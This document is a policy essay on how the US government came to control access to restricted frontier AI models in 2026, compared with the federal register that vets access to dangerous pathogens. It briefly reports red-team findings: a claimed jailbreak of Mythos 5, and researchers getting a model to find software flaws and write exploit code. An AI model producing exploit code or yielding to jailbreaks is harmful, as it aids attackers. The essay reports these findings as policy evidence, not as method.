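Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models, even when the White House objected in April. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI had opened a new model only to customers the administration had approved.

### The executive order of 2 June

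President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cyber security on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Phone calls from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the signing (Tillipman, 2026, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Some critics thought the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and others feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 and kept a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

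Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model. A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

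"Collaborate" could mean anything from commenting on a developer's proposed list to striking names off it. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out on Mondaq that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. It also has no provisions for recording who they are, publishing their names or removing one that misbehaves. Still, officials cannot help choose partners without seeing at least some of the candidates, so Section 3(b)(iii) involves some disclosure, but only for covered models and only for the early-access period.

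Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a new model. This does not affect officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology with intelligence uses, but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned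 of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The restriction also applied inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give a French engineer access, whether the engineer was in California or Paris. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

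Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no way to check nationality on the spot. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An internet address can show roughly where a request comes from, but not the user's citizenship. Checking the citizenship of that many people would have been an enormous job even with months to prepare.

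Mythos had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. That was still not enough, because knowing that a bank has access does not show which members of its security team are foreign. A government that wants to restrict access by citizenship would have to make developers record users' citizenship beforehand, which would make any leak of the list more harmful. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking nationality.

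The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of what prompted the order. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers about Fable. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

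Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a cyber security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those posed by other public models.

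The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce office that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the public case for the shutdown was weak, although officials may have had information they did not share.

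Kessler also said that Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce does not need their formal agreement to send such a letter, and it sent this one without an interagency review. Commerce therefore acted alone in issuing an order that made two models unavailable to every user in the world within hours.

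### Annex A

Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Under the main provision, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. This avoided the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to check that an organisation was in the annex, not its employees' nationalities.

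The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier in June, so the government left out many of Anthropic's chosen partners. The letter cleared only American organisations, so foreign ones were excluded.

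Semafor reported that officials were worried that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The officials must therefore have known some of the names on Anthropic's list, though neither side has disclosed whether Anthropic supplied them.

Commerce now had approval power over who could use Mythos 5. Unlike the White House in April, it was acting as a regulator and could penalise Anthropic for disobeying. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and controls remained for every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The passages reporters quoted include no standard for adding or removing an organisation and no way to appeal. It is unclear whether Commerce drew up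 the list itself or cut down one Anthropic had proposed.

Annex A seems never to have become public. Semafor, Axios and Bloomberg all quoted the letter but did not reproduce the annex. Anthropic described the recipients only as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". More than a month later, the senators' letter of 3 August 2026 gave no more detail, calling them "a defined set of trusted partners". A company that was not in the annex could not tell whether the government considered it a risk or had not yet assessed it.

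Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for anyone, so the annex had lost its legal purpose. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, so officials kept some influence over the list.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside computing power for government testing. It did not publicly commit to sending officials its access list. Anthropic therefore promised the government much more information about its models and safeguards than about the people using them.

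### GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers

On the same day as the Annex A letter, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which describes the users as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The preview had roughly 20 approved customers, and O'Brien reported that OpenAI had not named any of them.

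OpenAI's announcement suggests that it chose its partners and told the government who they were. But officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), and Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list". The press accounts are probably closer to what happened, because OpenAI also complained in the announcement that "this kind of government access process" kept the best tools from people who needed them, which would be an odd complaint if it had only shared names.

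No report mentions a legal order to OpenAI, but refusing a request would have been risky because the company had just seen Commerce force a competitor to withdraw two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. The government's test for covered frontier models was not due until August, so officials were shaping the list of users before they had a finished way to decide which models were dangerous enough to need one.

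CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. The two lists of 26 June differed mainly in the legal power behind them:

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | More than 100 US institutions | Roughly 20 customers |
| Basis for the restriction | Export controls, with penalties | A government request |
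| Names | Unpublished annex | OpenAI declined to name them |
| End of the restriction | Commerce lifted controls on 30 June | General release on 9 July |

### Gold Eagle and the standing system

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It collects reports of flaws, coordinates checks on them and decides which repairs are most urgent. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) does not mention any role in deciding who gets AI models.

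Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle would have that role. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told CNBC that it would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The article also reported that partner lists would need government approval. In its denial, the White House added that the companies alone decided the "timing and scope" of releases.

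The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Lutnick decided who could have Mythos 5, and when he lifted the controls he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The denial may have been accurate as a description of the law in mid-July, when neither company was under an export order, but the companies still had reason to be careful. Kessler told the House committee that the companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

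The evidence that Gold Eagle became a gatekeeper is much weaker. It comes from one anonymous source, and the companies' later documents mention a government role only in reviews for Anthropic's highest cyber tier. Officials may be more involved than these documents suggest, but there is no public evidence that the government approves every organisation on either company's list, let alone the thousands of individuals on OpenAI's.

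### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for covered frontier models. On 4 August officials showed it to selected companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

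Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models are exempt. The exemption makes sense for access lists, which cannot cover downloadable models, but it does not address the risk from a downloadable model with the same abilities.

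The framework reportedly has detailed requirements for the 30-day review. Developers or agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. It was much less clear which trusted partners would get the model next, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. That could be a problem for an access list, since someone has to keep the list secure and answer for its mistakes.

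By September, companies were confused about the trusted-partner programme, according to The Information. Companies that had missed the August meetings were at a particular disadvantage. More than 25 organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). They argued that secrecy favoured the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the preview and would have to guess at the rules.

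Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that had requested records of the reviews, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis. The Act lets people request records from federal agencies, with exceptions for classified information and trade secrets. It does not cover a list that only a company holds. Once an agency has a copy, people can request it, so a promise to keep it confidential would have to rest on one of those exceptions or on a separate law.

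The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, has since written a memo proposing independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners.

### The case for government approval

Officials have a reasonable argument for having a say in who gets these models. A developer earns money from its customers and may not want to examine them closely. It also cannot see classified intelligence, so an application from a foreign telecommunications company might look respectable to Anthropic even though an intelligence agency knows that the company has close links to a hostile government. If the concern about the South Korean firm was justified, a developer using its own checks admitted an organisation that the government would have refused.

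Early access also lets defenders, such as power grid operators, look for flaws in their own systems before the public, including criminals, gets the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supported the executive order for this reason and doubted that 30 days would be enough. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers might overlook such organisations when choosing partners, especially if these organisations are their smallest customers.

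A department that had to publish rules and invite comments could not have acted within three days of a release. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass cited the two weeks it took to reach the partial clearance as evidence that the government had moved quickly, and Kessler told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. But acting quickly is only valuable if the decision is sound, and the department has not published the evidence that would show whether this one was.

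This argument most strongly supports letting officials see the names. An agency can compare a list with its intelligence and warn a developer about a particular user without having to approve or reject the rest. The argument also supports a power to block users in exceptional cases, such as a company controlled by a hostile state. It gives little support for keeping the general criteria secret. The Next Web suggested that a published framework could show adversaries what the government checks, but noted that the administration had not made this argument publicly. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who runs the review and how long it takes.

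The government's files could also leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

### Objections to approval

OpenAI argued against making government approval permanent because it kept the model from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company said it had agreed only because this seemed the best route to a general release. It was also working with the administration on a repeatable process for future models, so it was objecting to restricting access to a government-approved group and remained willing to let the government test models first. OpenAI also stood to lose sales during a long preview, but that doesn't make its point about defenders wrong.

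Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the trusted-partner provision because it gives the government a role in choosing who gets access. On this view, publishing the criteria would not solve the problem, because officials could still use their influence to favour some companies.

At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest American models. Granados Hernández, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued that Washington could then grant or withdraw access at will, which would encourage allies to look for other suppliers. The June shutdown gave allies a good reason to do so, since even organisations that had passed Anthropic's vetting lost access overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that decisions about who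 may use these models were moving out of open politics and into national security.

Other critics accept that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but want a law to govern how it does so. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that the export order did not meet that standard. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, according to O'Brien.

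The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, made a similar argument in August. They acknowledged that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns and called for a framework set in law. They worried that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheap and don't depend on decisions in Washington.

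The senators asked the administration to answer nine requests within 30 days. They wanted to know which officials decide on customer access, what legal authority those officials rely on, and how the government will avoid cutting off American users, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk. They also asked how a company could challenge a restriction, including what notice it would get and whether it could submit technical evidence. They requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if needed, which would let the public see the rules while keeping sensitive details secret.

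### Objections to secrecy

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects that outsiders cannot tell how the review works. She asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who decides who gets access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She also objects that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access without published criteria, so researchers, small firms and civil society groups would be unable to make a case for joining them.

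She points to older export controls as a better model. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules, so companies could work out whether they needed a licence, but it kept its assessment methods classified. It could do much the same for trusted partners, publishing the requirement that they defend critical infrastructure and meet certain security standards while keeping secret any intelligence about a particular applicant. A rejected company might still not learn the full reason, but it would know what the government was looking for.

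Tillipman, who writes about government procurement, is mainly concerned that the standard for covered models is hidden, though she thinks the tests should stay confidential because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. She also warns that a voluntary system can become compulsory through government contracts. An agency buying AI could give a higher score to developers that take part in the review, then make participation a condition of bidding. Its contractors might require the same of their suppliers. FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, similarly started as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was eventually written into law.

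The same could happen with access lists. A developer that refused to let officials help choose its partners might lose federal contracts, even though the executive order describes the arrangement as voluntary. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the general standard for assessing models and that the NSA supply classified details in a confidential annex. A similar division could apply to users, with public criteria and a confidential list of names.

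Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the combination of secrecy and voluntary rules. The groups that wrote to the White House in September included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They disagree about how much the government should regulate, but all wanted to know how the reviews worked. Tech Policy Press compared the framework with the approval of medicines and vehicles, where published criteria and records let courts, journalists and independent experts examine the government's decisions.

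Few of these critics asked for the names of the trusted partners. Protect Democracy came closest with its earlier request for records on participants in the government's reviews. The senators did not ask for Annex A, although their questions about customer access gave them an obvious reason to. De Mooy proposed yearly statistics on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and their outcomes, but no equivalent figures for users. Publishing how many organisations applied, how many the government rejected and which sectors they came from would help show whether small hospitals and banks were getting access or whether it was going mostly to large technology companies.

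## The US pathogen register: vetting, secrecy, inspection and revocation

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves what to tell officials about their users. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, by contrast, must give a federal regulator the name of everyone with access to them, wait for it to approve each person, and allow unannounced inspections. The public gets totals but no names.

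The register is called the Federal Select Agent Program, and two agencies run it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to animals and plants.

### Why investigators had no complete list in 2001

The programme began as a control on shipments. *Balancing Security and Transparency for Research Involving Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020), by Samuel Edwin, then head of the CDC's half of the programme, traces it to a series of incidents in the mid-1990s, including one in 1995 in which a man ordered plague bacteria. Under a 1996 law, the health department listed dangerous agents and set rules for transferring them between laboratories. A laboratory that already had a listed agent and never shipped it did not have to report it.

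In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores were all of the Ames strain, so the FBI and postal inspectors needed to know which laboratories had it. The CDC gave them a list of laboratories registered to work with anthrax, but the investigators could not be sure it was complete.

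The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators made their own list of laboratories that had the anthrax strain used in the 2001 attacks. They went through the CDC's records of every anthrax transfer between 1997 and 2001, subpoenaed inventories from more than 100 high-security laboratories, interviewed scientists and read published papers that mentioned the strain. They identified 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad, then collected each laboratory's entry records for the rooms where it kept the anthrax.

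By 2007 genetic tests had tied the letters to a single flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, had created its contents in October 1997, but the institute's door records went back only to August 1998. To cover the missing ten months, agents read notebooks and scientific papers, interviewed researchers, and checked names against the list of staff with the up-to-date vaccinations required for entry. They identified 131 people with access to the suite where Ivins kept the flask and 246 with access to a second building, though the two lists may overlap. Another 42 had entered a commercial laboratory that received a sample.

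Poor records slowed the work. Investigators found that Ivins had not logged 14 withdrawals from the flask, and his log did not account for about 220 millilitres, roughly a fifth of the original contents. According to PBS's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*, the personnel database at Fort Detrick omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still included 80 who had left.

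The times in the door records mattered as much as the names. Ivins spent more than 31 hours in the laboratory on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with under nine hours in the first seven months of that year combined. The records also helped clear Steven Hatfill, an earlier suspect, who had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins sent the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) discussed the difficulty of quantifying how closely the spores in the letters were related to those in the flask.

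A complete register of laboratories would have saved the investigators some time at the start, but it would not have led them to one person, because the army institute held anthrax legitimately. To identify a person, they needed staff names, a log of entries and an inventory of what had left the flask.

### Getting onto the register

Congress extended the controls to possession in June 2002. Every holder of a listed agent, apart from some exempt groups such as diagnostic laboratories, had 90 days to notify the government. The current law is *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* in the U.S. Code, usually cited as section 262a. The detailed rules for agents that threaten people are in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which the government has amended many times since and publishes in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

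US officials put *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, on the select agent list after considering how it affects people, how contagious it is and whether doctors can treat it. They must review the list at least every two years. The bacterium is also in Tier 1, a group of agents that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. President Obama ordered the creation of this group in 2010, partly because he was concerned that a single set of rules did not match security to risk.

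The university applies to the CDC, describing the agent, the work and where it will happen. It also sends plans for security, protecting staff from infection and handling emergencies. The CDC must be satisfied that the purpose is lawful and may inspect the building before deciding. If it approves, the university becomes a registered entity and gets a certificate, which lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and particular activities. The university must get permission before it changes any of these or replaces key staff. Some experiments, such as those that could make an agent resistant to important drugs, need separate approval even at a registered laboratory.

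A hospital that finds plague in a patient's sample does not have to register. It must report the finding immediately and, normally within seven days, either destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory. The regulator therefore learns about the sample without having to register every hospital that might find plague.

The university must also appoint a responsible official, who has the authority to enforce the rules and must be on site. The official inspects every registered room at least once a year and records how the university has corrected any problems. If the official leaves, the university may keep working with the bacteria only if it appoints a replacement the government has already vetted. AI developers ask organisations for a team lead or an administrator, but neither role carries comparable legal duties.

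### Checking each person

The regulator must approve each person by name before they may have access to a pathogen. The rules define access as the ability to get hold of a pathogen, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it. Cleaners and repair workers who might come near a pathogen can enter without approval only if an approved person stays with them. Anthropic, by contrast, lets the administrator of an approved organisation add people without a new application.

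Each applicant submits personal details and fingerprints for a security risk assessment. The FBI checks this information against criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, and the programme uses the result to approve or refuse access. According to Edwin, the FBI also monitors approved people between assessments. By law, the Attorney General may use the submitted names only to check whether someone falls into a category that could bar them. A similar limit in an AI law would help address the fear that officials might use an access list for other purposes.

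The law bars these groups, whom it calls restricted persons:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the United States illegally
- nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has found to support international terrorism
- people who have been in a mental institution under a formal commitment, or whom an authority has "adjudicated as a mental defective", in the law's dated wording
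- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces

The regulator has more discretion over anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, knowing involvement with a violent organisation or being a foreign agent. It may refuse them, limit their access or let them work. It can also refuse someone when necessary to protect public health and safety.

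The regulator must notify applicants it refuses, and they have 180 days to appeal in writing. Officials can rely on intelligence that the applicant never sees. If the case goes to court, a judge can examine this intelligence privately and may let the government give the applicant a summary. Companies left out of the Commerce Department's Annex A had no comparable published procedure.

Approval lasts up to three years, although the statute would allow the university to wait five years before resubmitting someone's name. If the university ends a person's access, it must report this immediately and give the reason.

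An FBI check can find only what is already in a database. According to PBS, a psychological report on Ivins said that he had a diagnosable mental illness when the army hired him in 1980 and that it should have disqualified him from a security clearance. For Tier 1 agents such as plague, the university must therefore assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep doing so afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions involving themselves or their colleagues that could make the work unsafe, and the university briefs them every year on the signs of an insider threat. The rules let the university design most of the assessment, so the quality depends on the institution, as it would under SecureBio's proposal for access to biology models.

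### Keeping track of the bacteria

The university must keep the kind of records that the anthrax investigators struggled to reconstruct. These include a current list of approved people and a log of who entered the areas with select agents, with the date and time of each entry. For bacteria in long-term storage, the university must also record the strain, its source, the number of containers, where each is kept, and who took it out and returned it. It must explain any discrepancy in writing. When a lead scientist arrives or leaves, it must audit everything in long-term storage under that person's control.

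Even a perfect inventory may not reveal a theft. Security examiners who studied Fort Detrick said that a malicious worker could grow more of a pathogen, or hide the removal of a small amount, according to PBS. The vial count would still be right. The inventory can help investigators after a theft, though.

The rules also let the university destroy these records after three years. Investigators did not tie the letters to the army's flask until more than five years after the attacks. If they had waited until then to request door records from 2001, a laboratory following today's minimum could already have destroyed them. The problem would be worse for AI models if a developer kept its logs for only 30 days.

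The regulator must authorise each shipment of bacteria to another laboratory in advance, and both laboratories must normally have a registration that covers the agent. Authorisation lasts 30 days, or less if the facts supporting it change. An approved person must pack the shipment, and the recipient must confirm its arrival within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must report it immediately.

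Small amounts of certain toxins are exempt from registration. A registered laboratory that supplies them must still identify the recipient, document a legitimate need and report suspicious activity. These requirements resemble the lighter checks that OpenAI makes for Daybreak Blue, except that federal officials can demand to see the laboratory's paperwork.

If the university discovers that bacteria are missing, it must immediately tell the regulator and law enforcement, even if it later finds them. It must also immediately report any release that exposes a worker or escapes the main containment barriers. A full written report is due within seven days. The regulator therefore learns about accidents, which an access list alone would not show.

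### Inspection, suspension and revocation

Inspectors can visit without warning and copy any relevant record. They examine laboratories, compare the stock with the inventory, and read training files, incident reports and the minutes of safety committees. They may also visit the room where guards watch the security cameras. In 2018 inspections lasted between one and ten days.

The regulator can deal with minor problems through a corrective action plan, which the laboratory agrees to follow. For more serious problems, it can suspend or revoke the registration if the laboratory breaks the rules, if someone who owns or controls it falls into a barred category, or if public health and safety require it. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them.

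An organisation whose registration is revoked has 30 days to appeal, and the revocation stays in force until the regulator reaches a final decision. Fines can reach $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Criminal penalties include up to five years in prison. The programme can also refer cases to the FBI or the health department's inspector general.

Revoking access to plague bacteria is harder than revoking access to a hosted AI model, which the developer can do remotely by switching off an account. A laboratory that loses its registration still has the bacteria, so the regulator relies on the laboratory to secure them and then has to make sure it transfers or destroys them.

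### What stays secret

Section 262a(h) exempts the register from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation, and any federal agency that receives the information from them. It also covers federal agencies that run registered laboratories, and those that fund select agent work and receive the information from the grantee. Congress backdated the rule to 1996, so it also protects records from the original transfer scheme.

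| Information | What an agency may release under the Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|
| Registration and transfer documents | Nothing, including details taken from them that identify a laboratory, its location or its agents |
| The national database of laboratories and agents | Nothing specific to a site |
| Security measures at a particular laboratory | Nothing |
| A laboratory's notice of a theft, loss or release | Nothing |
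| Inspection reports | No part that identifies a laboratory, its location or its agents, if the agency decides that publication would endanger public health or safety |
| Totals, general security policies and other information | Whatever the ordinary rules of the Act allow |

The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* quotes an almost identical provision for agricultural agents. Under that version, an agency withholds parts of an inspection report if publishing them would endanger animals, plants or products made from them.

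The secrecy has limits. Agencies cannot use the section to withhold information from Congress or to refuse disclosure that another federal law or a treaty requires. If an agent escapes and officials decide that the release threatens public health or safety, they must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. When a federal laboratory reports a theft, loss or release, the health secretary must notify two congressional committees within 72 hours and update them within 14 days. Congress also gets a yearly report on incidents at all registered laboratories.

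According to Edwin, state health officials receive a current list of the registered entities in their state so that they can prepare for emergencies. This creates another copy of part of the list. Section 262a(h) binds only federal agencies, so any legal protection for a state's copy must come from another law. The section also does not stop a laboratory from disclosing that it is registered, just as members of Project Glasswing can disclose their membership.

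Anyone can read the programme's annual totals. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered entities:

| Type of entity | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Academic | 36% |
| State, local and other non-federal government | 29% |
| Commercial | 17% |
| Federal government | 13% |
| Private | 5% |

Just over half of the entities were registered for Tier 1 agents. Active security assessments covered 8,902 people, and the programme denied access to 18 people. Inspectors made 196 visits, an average of just under one per entity. The report also covers enforcement and incidents, and lists the agents that laboratories most often register. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish similar figures for their restricted models without naming any customers.

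### Whether the secrecy goes too far

In January 2020, Edwin told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body, that the programme withheld the location of select agents, the names of people working with them and site-specific inspection findings because publishing them could create security risks. The programme aimed to release as much information as possible in a form that nobody could trace to a particular laboratory. The first annual totals it published were for 2015, more than a decade after the 2002 law.

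The security argument for secrecy is strongest for details that would help a thief, such as which building holds an agent or how its alarms work, and weaker for the fact that a university works on plague. Scientists publish under their own names and their institutions' names, and the anthrax investigators used such papers to help find laboratories with the Ames strain. A determined thief could do the same. An official list would still make the search quicker and include laboratories that publish little, so keeping it secret has some value.

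One drawback of this secrecy is that people who live near these laboratories can learn from the annual report how many incidents happened nationwide, but not whether any happened nearby. Journalists cannot easily check whether the same laboratory keeps breaking the rules, or whether inspectors treat a prestigious university more leniently than a small company. Members of Congress can ask for the laboratories' names, but they have to be interested enough to do so.

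Section 262a(h) protects accident notices more strictly than inspection reports. An agency can withhold an identifying passage from an inspection report only if it decides that publication would be dangerous. It must refuse a request for a laboratory's accident notice even if publication would do no harm. Congress could have required the same judgement for both, perhaps delaying publication until the laboratory had fixed the problem. That would have given the public more information about safety without disclosing current weaknesses.

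### The 2025 order on dangerous experiments

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a 2024 policy on overseeing such work was due to take effect the next day. The order instead gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

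The order also called for more openness about research than the select agent rules allow, though the register of laboratories holding select agents would stay secret. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) describes a system through which federally funded institutions would report dangerous experiments. The system was to provide a "publicly available source of information" about the research programmes and awards, including, where the law permitted, those the government had stopped. The reporting was not to compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property.

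The replacement policy came out in July 2026, about ten months late. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for some research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy also called for monitoring the risks of AI in this field, but did not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

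*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the policy bans funding for seven types of research, including work to revive extinct pathogens and to build "mirror life", microbes made of mirror images of natural molecules. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will now review projects that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new federal life science funding for up to five years. The policy seems to cover all pathogens, not only those on the select agent list.

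Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation worried that the policy's vague wording would make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The 40 projects the government had paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remained paused.

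It is unclear whether the government has set up the public source of information that the order called for. Agencies had 120 days from July, until late November 2026, to issue detailed instructions. Any public record may leave out privately funded experiments. The order called for including them as far as the law allowed, but the administration needs a new law from Congress to manage the risks of private research. The select agent rules already apply to private laboratories because they depend on who holds a pathogen, not who funds the work.

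## What the pathogen register's compliance record shows

The pathogen register's mixed results are useful evidence of what a confidential list can achieve. Laboratories have reported no thefts since the duty to report began in 2003. But most of the best-known failures came to light through outsiders or by chance, and auditors found accidents in the programme's own records that it had not identified.

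### What the annual figures show

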